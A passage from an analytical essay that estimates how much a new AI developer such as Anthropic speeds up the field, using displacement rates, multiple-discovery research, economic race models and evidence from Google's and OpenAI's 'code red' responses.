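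Her donations or her influence on the company's safety practices might still outweigh the extra progress she causes, but she would have to compare them with that progress instead of assuming it is zero.

### A world without Anthropic

Much of the disagreement about Anthropic's effect concerns where its people and money would otherwise have gone. Some critics argue that when a developer drops out, frontier development loses that developer's engineers, chips and money. Others reply that the engineers would join a competitor unless somebody offered them different work. This reply is convincing for most of Anthropic's staff, at least over the first few years, because its competitors were short of the same people. The founders are a harder case because some might have left the field.

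It is unclear whether Anthropic's founders would have advanced AI as much as Anthropic has if they had all stayed at OpenAI. A single company can use all its chips for one large model, but more researchers sharing the same chips can each run fewer experiments, and two companies will probably try a wider range of ideas. The founders might also have spent much of their time arguing with Altman, given how little Dario Amodei reportedly trusted him. Certainty about any of this seems unwarranted, and a range for d of, say, 0.5 to 1 would be easier to defend than either endpoint.

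The dispute about money is mostly about Amazon, which agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Amazon competes with Microsoft in renting out computing power, and Microsoft already had a close partnership with OpenAI, so Amazon had a strong reason to back some developer. If Anthropic had turned it down, Amazon could have funded another company and helped it hire from the leading laboratories. People who doubt this think no other available team was as good. Both sides could be right, because the money might have gone into AI anyway but produced less progress. In that case, d would be high for investment and lower for research capability.

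Anthropic's later investors had more alternatives. Without Anthropic, a fund that had promised its clients shares in AI companies would have invested in another one, but an investor choosing between Anthropic and government bonds might have bought the bonds. So some of the money Anthropic has raised would probably not have gone to another AI developer.

Some critics add that two later developers, xAI and Inflection, started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race. Others think ChatGPT would have prompted them anyway. Inflection was founded in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT cannot explain its founding, though it may explain much of the company's later funding. This dispute concerns Anthropic's second-order effect, not d.

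### Ideas

Any number of people can use the same idea, unlike a chip. If the person who would have had an idea is missing, the effect depends on how long somebody else takes to find it.

Researchers have often found the same thing at about the same time. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists famous examples, including Newton and Leibniz, who both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, who applied for telephone patents almost simultaneously. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled 148 inventions that several people had made independently. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

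Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He held that independent simultaneous discoveries, which he called multiples, are the rule in science, and that a discovery with only one discoverer would have been a multiple if that person hadn't published first. One of Merton's better arguments, as the historian John Hedley Brooke recounts, was that scientists' strong concern with priority suggests they expect others to make the same discovery soon.

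A list of 148 multiples leaves out the inventions that only one person made, so it does not show how common multiples are. Merton's claim that others would have made those inventions too, had they not been forestalled, is hard to test because rivals usually stop looking once somebody has published. Historians also disagree about what counts as the same discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes the objection that even the conservation of energy, a standard example, was not really one simultaneous discovery.

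More recent work uses computers to search for multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) represents each paper by a "future vector", a list of numbers that reflects the later research connected with it, and looks for papers whose vectors nearly coincide. The search found 18,417 candidates. The researchers checked 80 with more than 300 citations and confirmed 64 as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same authors had spread their findings over several papers. That leaves 34 independent discoveries, about 43 per cent of the candidates checked. This figure does not give the share of all discoveries that somebody else would soon have made, because the method had already selected these papers as likely multiples.

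This research makes it plausible that ideas are often replaceable within a few years, especially in a field where thousands of people work on the same problems with similar tools. Over time, d for ideas can only rise as others find more of what the missing developer would have found, whereas d for chips tends to fall as factories adjust. A six-month delay in finding an idea matters little to someone who cares about the state of AI in 2040, but a great deal to someone who thinks the next two years are critical.

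### What a matching lag measures

The usual evidence that AI ideas are replaceable is how quickly competitors match a new model. In an internal document that leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting protection against competitors. Quartz mentioned the document in late 2025 and concluded that every advantage is temporary when competitors can match a breakthrough in months.

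Analysts have measured these lags most carefully for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* reports that open models overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about sixteen months after its release, and roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, after about seven months. The research group Epoch AI later put the average lag at three months on its index of model capabilities.

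The gap has since widened. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks that readers were discussing in 2026, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private tests probably give the better estimate, because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the questions. The analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still some months behind the best closed ones.

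The lag of 8 to 10 months between the leading developer and its followers usually understates how long the followers would have taken to reach the same capability without the leader, because they benefited from the leader's work. They had seen its model, so they knew that the capability was possible and often roughly how the leader had achieved it. They could also train their own models on its answers, hire people who had worked on it, and point to its success when they asked investors for money.

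Suppose there are four plausible ways to build a new kind of model, only one works, and a rival needs six months to try each. Once the leader has shown which one works, the rival matches it in six months. Without the leader, the rival tries them one at a time in no particular order and needs two and a half attempts on average, or fifteen months. An observer who sees only the six-month lag would therefore underestimate the rival's average time without the leader by nine months. The rival could still finish in six months by trying all four at once, but it would have to pay for all four attempts.

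Computer security provides an example of how much easier it is to work from someone else's answer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. An attacker can see from a fix where the flaw was, so the cost of building an attack from it is a poor guide to what it would have cost to find the flaw without it.

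People who study multiple discovery also have to distinguish independent discoveries from copies. *The survival of scientific stylization* (2023) counts papers as twins only if they appeared in the same year, and mentions later papers that merely mimic earlier ones. In AI, even a short gap between papers does not prove independence, because a team can read a paper and reproduce its method within weeks.

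The lag between a leader's release and a rival's is occasionally longer than the rival would have needed on its own. The rival may already have an equally good model that it has not released, or may abandon a nearly finished project because the leader got there first. Competition also shortens lags by making rivals hurry, an effect separate from imitation. The best evidence about independent discovery is therefore what a rival was doing before it knew of the leader's result. If its records show that it had already chosen the same method and scheduled a training run for three months later, three months is a reasonable estimate of the delay, even if the gap between releases was different.

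## Models of how rivals respond to one more competitor

A founder who knows her displacement rate, d, still has to estimate her rivals' response, r. Economists have modelled such responses since the 1970s, first for firms racing to a patent and more recently for AI developers. The models differ even on whether r is positive, mostly because they use different assumptions about costs, prizes and information. They are therefore more useful for learning what r depends on than for estimating its size.

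### Complements, substitutes and the multiplier

Two firms' efforts are strategic complements if more effort by one makes the other do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes the other do less. Two shops on the same street may each stay open later because the other does. When two boats fish the same lake, one may go out less if the other catches more, because fewer fish are left.

Suppose that each of two firms, A and B, changes its effort by b units whenever the other changes its own by one unit. A new investor then pushes A to add one unit. B reacts by adding b, A reacts to that by adding b², and so on. The total increase is

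1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1/(1 − b)

If b = 0.5, an initial one-unit increase in A's effort eventually raises total effort by 2 units, about 1.33 from A and 0.67 from B. If b = −0.5, A's effort still rises by about 1.33 units, but B cuts back by about 0.67, so the total rises by only about 0.67. The total converges only if b is between −1 and 1. At b = 1, each round of reactions is as large as the one before, so the firms escalate until they run out of money or chips.

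The multiplier applies to the initial push, whereas r applies to the entrant's effort after all the reactions. With one rival, r equals b. In the first example, B adds 0.67 units and A adds 1.33, a ratio of 0.5. Doubling an entrant's actual effort would be a mistake, because that effort already includes its reactions to the rival.

With several rivals, r differs from b because the rivals also react to one another, which amplifies their responses when efforts are complements and dampens them when efforts are substitutes. If two incumbents each respond with a slope of 0.3 to everyone else's combined effort, each adds about 0.43 units for every unit the newcomer puts in, so r is about 0.86. If the slope is −0.3, each cuts back by about 0.23 units, so r is about −0.46.

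### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled identical firms racing to make a discovery, with a prize only for the first to succeed. Each firm invests once, at the start. A larger investment gives it a better chance of success in any given month, but who finishes first also depends on luck. If another firm joins, each of the others is less likely to win, so each invests less. The discovery still comes sooner on average, because more firms are trying.

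Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply also called *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed how firms pay. Each firm in their model pays a fixed cost at the start, then keeps paying until one of them succeeds. Another rival still lowers a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the time for which the firm expects to pay, so a higher rate of spending adds less to its expected total cost than it would with fewer rivals. This second effect is stronger, so each firm spends at a higher rate when a rival joins.

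A simple case shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a firm must spend four times as much to double its monthly chance of success, and firms value a prize next year as highly as one today. A third firm then joins two others without taking any of their people or equipment.

| When a third firm joins two | Costs paid up front (Loury) | Costs paid as work proceeds (Lee and Wilde) |
|---|---|---|
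| Spending of each existing firm | falls 11% | rises 44% |
| Average wait for the discovery | falls 29% | falls 44% |
| Response rate r | −0.25 | about 0.61 |

When firms pay their costs up front, each of two firms spends 1/8 of the prize's value, and each of three spends 1/9. A third firm's entry therefore leads each incumbent to cut its spending by 1/72 of the prize's value. Together, the two incumbents cut 1/36, which is a quarter of what the newcomer spends.

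Frontier AI has costs of both kinds. Data centres ordered years ahead resemble Loury's investment, while salaries and chips rented by the month are closer to Lee and Wilde's. But Lee and Wilde's result depends on the race ending when somebody wins. AI developers have kept spending after a rival's release because there is always a next model to build, so a new competitor does not obviously shorten the time they have to keep paying.

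Using different assumptions, Sah and Stiglitz argued in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* that the amount of research in a market may not depend on the number of firms. If so, a newcomer doesn't increase the total, because its rivals reduce their own research by as much as it adds.

In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field, Gilbert (2006) concluded that no theoretical prediction about competition and innovation holds under all market conditions. The effect depends largely on whether a firm can keep others from using its invention. If it can, competition usually strengthens the incentive to innovate, because a monopolist that already sells a profitable product gains only the difference between the new profits and the old, whereas a competitive firm has little old profit to lose. If it cannot, each additional firm that might invent the same thing reduces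 every firm's reward. AI developers are probably nearer to the second situation, since rivals have often matched a new model within months. Gilbert found little empirical support for the view that monopoly promotes new products, and some for the opposite view.

Jennifer Reinganum pointed out that the models of Loury and of Lee and Wilde are static, since each firm chooses one level of investment and never revises it. A real firm can change its investment as it watches its rivals advance. Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied races in which firms can respond this way in 1985 and 1987. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, place Harris and Vickers's papers in a line of work on how firms that fall behind become discouraged.

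Suppose two firms are racing for a prize worth 100 and the leader needs one more step to win. If the laggard draws level, each firm has an even chance of winning but expects to spend 30 before the race ends, so a tie is worth 20 to each. The leader therefore gains 80 by finishing before the laggard catches up, while the laggard gains 20 by catching up and should give up if catching up would cost more than that.

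The slope b is not constant in such a race. Incumbents may ignore a newcomer that starts far behind, and the newcomer may soon leave. They respond most strongly to a newcomer that catches up with them, so the same company could have an r near zero in its second year and a large r in its fifth.

### When a disaster would hit everyone

Models of patent races leave out a danger that many AI founders talk about. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that in ordinary R&D, safety testing delays a product, and the worst outcome is a lost investment and a damaged reputation. In a race to build very powerful AI, safety testing may determine whether the technology is valuable or ruinous.

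*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a well-known model of a race to build AI. As Emery, Park and Trager describe it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest performance wins, and the probability that its AI causes no disaster equals its safety level.

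Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and care only about winning. If the best team has a capability of 0.8 and the next best 0.5, the weaker team cuts its safety to zero to have any chance. The stronger team can then set its safety level just under 0.3, the size of its lead, and still win, so the chance of disaster is about 70 per cent.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If each team's capability falls at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). The gap is a third with two teams, a quarter with three and a sixth with five, and the average chance of disaster is 67, 75 and 83 per cent respectively. Armstrong and his colleagues likewise found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more for winning than skill does. In this example, an extra team that lands behind the best two changes neither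 the lead nor the risk. The model predicts how careful the winner is, but not how soon it wins.

More surprisingly, they also found that when teams are hostile enough to each other, the danger grows as they learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues found that this result depends on assuming that the slightest advantage guarantees victory. In their model, luck also affects who wins. Teams that discover they are close cut corners on safety, while teams that discover they are far apart compete less. The corner-cutting effect dominates when a small lead almost settles the race, but when luck matters more, public knowledge often makes the race safer. Emery and colleagues also let the losers' AI cause a disaster, which raised the danger, partly because each team relied on the others to be careful.

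An entrant that publishes impressive results reveals to its rivals how close it is. On this account, rivals become less careful if they learn that the entrant is nearly equal to them in a race where small leads matter, and may become more careful if they learn that they are well ahead.

### Sharing a fixed pool of resources

An entrant can speed up AI development even if it only takes people, chips and money that its rivals would have used. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so the technology arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

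Suppose an industry has 120 units of resources, split equally between two firms that each put half into speed and half into safety. Together they put 60 units into speed. A third firm then enters and takes 40 of the 120 units, leaving each rival with 40, and the added pressure leads all three to put 60 per cent into speed. That is 24 units per firm and 72 in all. Without the newcomer, its rivals would have put 20 of its 40 units into speed, so d is 20/24, or about 0.83. The pressure also leads each rival to put 24 of its own 40 units into speed instead of 20. That adds 8 units between them, so r is 8/24, or about 0.33. The net increase is 24 × (1 − 0.83 + 0.33), or 12 units, which is the rise from 60 to 72. This hypothetical example shows how acceleration can come entirely out of safety work, with no new chips or money.

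Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical number of firms above which all of them race even though each expects the outcome to be bad. Dziuda explained in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm may as well race and hope to win if a catastrophe would hit it either way. Each firm in the model is right to accept this argument that others would do it anyway, although all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

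If an investor gives every firm more resources, the technology always arrives sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, the extra resources can also make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Above that number, they make the outcome more dangerous.

Efforts to go faster are complements in this model, so if one firm can credibly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. The economists similarly conclude that a government project designed to put safety ahead of speed could make private firms more cautious, in which case it would be an entrant with a negative r.

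The assumption of a fixed pool of chips and money fits an entrant's first year or so better than its fifth, because the supply of both can grow by then.

### Labs that bring their own chips

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about displacement. Each lab has its own computing power, and another lab takes none of it away, so d is zero. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. Faster capabilities research leaves less time for safety research to accumulate, and a catastrophe caused by any lab ruins them all.

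Gan's main result is a formula for how fast such labs go. Suppose N equal labs are moving at the same speed, and one of them considers finishing a month earlier. It would receive its payoff sooner, which is worth a fraction ρ of that payoff, where ρ is the monthly discount rate (r in Gan's notation). It would also have a better chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership.

To value that chance, let W be the combined worth of all N labs if they survive, and let p be the share of W that goes to the winner as a prize. Each lab's expected payoff is W/N. Each month's lead raises a lab's odds against a rival by a fraction of about k. For a lab with a 1/N chance of winning, a month's lead therefore raises that chance by about k × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N), which equals k(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this increase by the prize, pW, and dividing by the expected payoff gives a gain of k(N − 1)p/N, as a fraction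 of that payoff.

The cost is extra danger. Let V be the danger that the industry adds for each month it saves. One lab accounts for only 1/N of the industry's danger, so it adds V/N by finishing a month earlier. It keeps speeding up until the cost equals the gain:

V/N = ρ + k(N − 1)p/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nρ + k(N − 1)p

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay would reduce the industry's danger by at least this hurdle. If a common rule set the same speed for every lab, no lab could gain on another and the danger would count in full, so the hurdle would be only ρ.

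In Gan's main example, ρ is 0.25 per cent, k is 0.075 and p is one half. With three labs, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Most of the three-lab hurdle comes from the contest for the prize. The prize is worth three times what a lab's business would be worth without it, and Gan kept that ratio when he changed the number of labs.

| | Two labs | Three labs | Four labs |
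|---|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle, per month | 5.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of computing power used for capability research | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of the takeoff period | 27.7 months | 18.0 months | 14.6 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% |

Adding a third lab shortens the takeoff period by almost ten months, and adding a fourth shortens it by a little over three. A fifth makes no difference, because labs already put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research and must keep the other 5 per cent for safety.

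The ten months come entirely from the rivals' reaction, because in this model no lab learns from another's research. When the third lab enters, it uses 50 per cent of one lab's computing power for capability research, and each of the other two raises its share from 11 to 50 per cent. Together the two rivals add 78 points, compared with the entrant's 50, so r is about 1.6. When the fifth lab enters, r is zero.

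None of these figures is estimated from data, and Gan describes them as a scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that three racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose k to produce that share. The column for three labs therefore restates his assumptions, and the other two columns follow from them. His k implies that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5, which nobody has measured. With k half as large, three labs take 29.4 months, and with k twice as large they take 14.6.

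Gan also assumes, more importantly for entry, that the industry's total danger at any given speed stays fixed as labs join. Each lab then accounts for a smaller part of it and has less reason to slow down. If every lab instead brings its own danger, a case he also considers, his formula gives hurdles of about 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four. A third lab still makes the others speed up, though by much less, and a fourth makes them slow down slightly. Total danger still rises in his calculations because more labs are creating it. The sign of r for the fourth lab therefore depends on whether an extra developer adds a new source of danger or takes a share of an existing one, and the historical record cannot show which it does.

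Labs in the model also react to better safety research. Gan calculated the effect of making that research 25 per cent more productive. If the labs kept to the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the extra safety leads them to go faster, raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the chance falls only to 66 per cent. An entrant that shares its safety discoveries with everyone would still reduce the risk, but its rivals would cancel about a quarter of the benefit by speeding up.

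### When one lab holds back

Under the same assumptions, the model also estimates what one lab achieves by almost stopping. If one of the three racing labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent of its computing power, the level a common rule would set for all three, its rivals cut their share only from 50 to 35 per cent. Because research has diminishing returns, that delays them by only about two months.

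When one of the three labs cuts back, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. If all three had cut back as far, it would have fallen to 6 per cent. Most of the drop from one lab's restraint comes from removing that lab's own contribution to the danger, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61 per cent if its rivals had not responded. A milder cut, to 10 per cent research, brings the rivals down only to 46 per cent research.

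The rivals need not slow down at all. When one lab eases off, each of the others becomes likelier to win the prize, which affects it in two ways. A lead changes a lab's chance of winning most when that chance is near one half, so a lab whose chance rises from a third towards a half has more reason to hurry. But it also has more to lose in a catastrophe. Gan showed that, for small changes among equal labs, rivals slow down if

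prize / value of a lab's other business > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two labs the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, exactly the ratio in his main example, so a small cut by one lab gets no response. With four labs the prize would have to be worth more than eight times the rest of the business.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to follow a firm that commits itself to caution, but in Gan's model rivals may become less cautious. Both results follow from the models' assumptions and are not evidence about what OpenAI or Google would do. Gan's condition is still useful as a guide to what to look for, because it implies that restraint is more likely to spread among a few labs competing for a dominant position than among many whose ordinary business would be nearly as valuable if they lost.

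If every lab published all its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of what it added. Gan found that the labs would then choose the same pace as under a common rule, which stretches the takeoff period to 69 months. Real releases, however, are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too. The result also does not cover a newcomer that publishes while its competitors keep their work secret, as OpenAI's founders planned to do if necessary.

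### Letting a rival go first

All of these models treat a rival mainly as a threat, but a rival's product can also serve as a test. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) studied two firms that each decide when to release a product that may be unsafe. A firm can release at once, which shows everyone whether the product is safe, or spend a period testing it privately. The first to release later keeps more than half of the market if its product proves safe. They use "entry" to mean the release of a product, so their results concern release dates and not research.

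Suppose two firms' products share the same flaws, so either both are safe or neither is, and there is a 20 per cent chance that they are unsafe. The whole market for a safe product is worth 1 unit per period, and an unsafe product costs its maker 4.5 units. A firm that releases alone in the first period expects to lose 0.1 units (0.2 × 4.5 − 0.8 × 1). If private tests reveal every flaw, both firms would do best to wait.

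Now suppose that the first firm to release keeps 60 per cent of the market. That is worth an extra 0.1 units in the 80 per cent of cases where the products are safe, or 0.08 on average. If the rival waits, a firm that releases early loses 0.1 and gains 0.08, so it should wait too. If the rival releases, a firm that joins it bears only half the loss, 0.05, and still gains 0.08 by not falling behind, so it should release. Both firms waiting and both releasing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing its choice alone. Choi and colleagues attribute the worse equilibrium, in which both release, to fear of missing out.

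With a stronger first-mover advantage, where the first firm keeps 70 per cent of the market, its gain is 0.16 and each firm releases early whatever the other does. If the first firm keeps only 55 per cent, its gain is 0.04 and both firms wait.

Small changes to the assumptions can also make the rival's release a reason to wait. If the share stays at 60 per cent, but the chance that the products are unsafe rises to 22.5 per cent and private tests catch only three-quarters of unsafe products, one firm releases while the other waits to see what happens. The second firm waits because the first firm's experience is a better test than any it could run itself. Release dates are then substitutes, so a newcomer willing to go first would give a cautious incumbent a reason to delay, at least until it had seen the result.

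Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not for a model that criminals have already copied. If the damage were permanent, a firm could not use what it learned from an early release to limit its own losses.

### Races with more than one equilibrium

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can adjust their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Society's ability to keep AI safe improves steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Once the more capable firm's AI exceeds what society can keep safe, both firms face a risk of disaster. The risk grows with the gap, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

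In this model, the firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, meaning that the leader stops at some distance beyond the safe level and waits. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

The model's payoff formula shows why a small risk of disaster does not stop firms from racing. Suppose two equal firms could increase their profits by 10 per cent a year by racing, while safety advances at half their top speed. If they slowed to match safety, their profits would grow by 5 per cent a year. Racing would have to carry a disaster risk of at least 5 per cent a year before slowing down became the better choice, even if each firm fully trusted the other. The firms in this model ignore harm to anyone else, so they tolerate more danger than the public would want. RAND, a policy research organisation, modelled a comparable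 trade-off between countries and also found that incentives favour acceleration under its assumptions.

In the middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, because the danger depends only on the more capable firm. A firm that pauses gives up profits without making anyone safer if its rival is going to race anyway. But if the rival is going to pause, a firm that pushes ahead creates the danger by itself. The models of Armstrong and of Gan leave less room for mutual restraint, because firms there choose once and cannot respond if a rival stops holding back.

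Fudenberg and Koh also considered firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until release. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Knowledge helps here because firms can use it to catch a rival that cuts corners, while in Armstrong's model it makes teams more likely to cut corners themselves.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that falls behind keeps developing at full speed instead of giving up, as it might in Harris and Vickers's race. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, so a firm that is behind saves nothing by stopping. Harris and Vickers's assumption that development is costly is probably more realistic for a small entrant, because frontier training costs billions of dollars.

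They did not model a third firm, but their result suggests how entry could have an effect out of proportion to its size. Suppose two developers are pacing, each because it expects the other to. If both expect a newcomer to race and catch up, they could lose their reason to wait, and both might switch to full speed. Measured against the newcomer's own effort, r would then be very large. If the two were already racing, the same newcomer might change nothing. A slope b cannot describe such a jump, which makes it hard to forecast. Equations alone also cannot show which equilibrium people would settle into, but experiments in which people play such races could help find out.

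## How rivals have been seen to respond

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had strangers play such a race online in pairs, each running an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a slightly larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

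Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything she had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of her moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups.

Even when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90 per cent, a player could gain by getting slightly ahead. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe will tie and earn £1.18. If she instead makes one unsafe move, she has a 90 per cent chance of winning the whole prize and earning £2.21, and a 10 per cent chance of losing it all, so she earns £1.99 on average.

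The researchers registered their main predictions before collecting any data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected players' taste for risk, measured by their choice of gambles, to predict how they played. But players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gambles did not predict their play. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time. That difference may not be due to risk alone, because the groups played in different months and drew on different populations. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the group with the 10 per cent maximum and only 23 per cent of the group with the 60 per cent maximum.

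Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The clearest was that a player was more likely to choose unsafe development if her opponent had done so in the previous round. In their fullest regression, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). A player who would choose unsafe development half the time after a safe move by her opponent would choose it about 65 per cent of the time after an unsafe one.

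This result deserves less confidence than a successful prediction would, because researchers who examine many patterns will find some by chance. The preregistered regression, which also allows for some pairs being less careful than others throughout, gives a coefficient of only 0.282. That would raise 50 per cent to 57, and it falls just short of statistical significance.

The evidence is weaker still for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, this pattern disappeared and even reversed slightly.

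To interpret their results, the researchers built a model that includes players who copy their opponent's last move. If two such players make the same first move, safe or unsafe, they repeat it for the whole race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms could likewise settle into either pacing or racing, depending on what each expected the other to do.

The experiment supports the idea that speed can be a strategic complement, at least when going faster means being less careful. But it can't be used to estimate a response rate for companies. Every player had one rival, so the experiment doesn't show how the same people would have behaved alone or against two. Players could speed up only by taking risks, whereas a company can also hire people or buy chips. A setback hurt only the player who caused it, unlike the shared disasters that many AI founders worry about. Players also made each choice within two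 minutes for a £2 prize, so their choices are weak evidence of what a board of directors would do.

The evidence on companies consists of emails, release schedules and executives' statements. It is much less tidy, but it concerns the people who make the decisions.

### Fear of losing position

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the best-known case. OpenAI hurried the chatbot out on 30 November 2022 after rumours of a similar product from Anthropic. In the "code red" that followed at Google, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, redirected several teams to speed up AI development, according to a New York Times report cited in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Google opened a test version of its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The week before, Pichai had promised investors that new AI technology would reach the public "very soon" (Bove 2023, *The A.I. wars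 heat up as Google makes a major play*). An article reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, says the public launch followed in March and that ChatGPT had probably pushed other companies to release.

Google already had a chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, and it was well known because one of the company's engineers had come to believe it was sentient. At a conference in October 2025, Pichai said that in a different world Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line", as quoted in NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Bard reached the public about four months after ChatGPT, so the remark, taken literally, is compatible with ChatGPT not having sped up Google's release at all. Pichai also had a motive to make Google sound close to a launch, because his host had just reminded the audience that a small San Francisco company had overtaken Google.

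His explanation of why Google had held back is better evidence of acceleration. He said the chatbot still had many problems and people would not have been okay with Google releasing it. If Google thought so in November and opened a test version ten weeks later, either the product improved very fast or Google lowered its standard for release. The reported code red makes the second explanation plausible. ChatGPT probably did bring Google's release forward, perhaps by several months, but without a public schedule from before November 2022, we can't determine by how much.

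Fear of OpenAI may not have been Google's only reason for releasing a chatbot. Pichai said that ChatGPT excited him because he knew "the window had shifted". OpenAI had shown that the public would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes, which reduced the risk to Google's reputation. Even a company that felt no threat from OpenAI could have learned this and released a chatbot sooner.

Google also changed its research in response to ChatGPT, according to Pichai. It started work on its Gemini models and merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. Google might have merged them eventually for other reasons, such as saving chips, so the evidence that the merger wouldn't have happened without ChatGPT is mostly its timing and Pichai's inclusion of it among the company's reactions. There is even less evidence that ChatGPT increased Google's investment, because Pichai says the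 company was already paying for its own chips, data centres and research teams before ChatGPT came out.

Three years later, in November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and at the start of December Altman declared a code red of his own at OpenAI. He told teams in a memo to delay work on autonomous agents, advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT, according to a commentary in UnHerd. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, less than a month after its previous one. The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push* presented the release as following the code red, and a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had built the model in response to Google.

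*OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported that outside companies, including Notion, Box and Zoom, had been testing GPT-5.2 for several weeks, so OpenAI must have finished it before the code red. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came that week. Executives do not like to admit that a competitor made them act, so her account of the date is weaker evidence than the testers' weeks of access. The code red may have changed the release date by days or weeks, but it did not change the timing of the research behind the model.

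OpenAI clearly shifted effort within the company. Simo said that a code red shows staff where to concentrate resources and what they can put off, and that more resources had gone to ChatGPT. Moving a hundred people from advertising to ChatGPT, for example, would increase work on ChatGPT without increasing the company's total effort. The response also appears to have been brief. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that Altman soon found Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared and expected to end the code red by January. Companies evidently respond to the losses they expect, even if the actual losses turn out to be smaller.

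Only the first of these two episodes shows how a rival responds to a new developer. OpenAI was founded partly to compete with Google, so Google's reaction to ChatGPT seven years later was part of the second-order effect of OpenAI's founding. OpenAI's code red in 2025 shows only how a leading company behaves when an established rival, in this case Google, catches up.

### Proof that a method works

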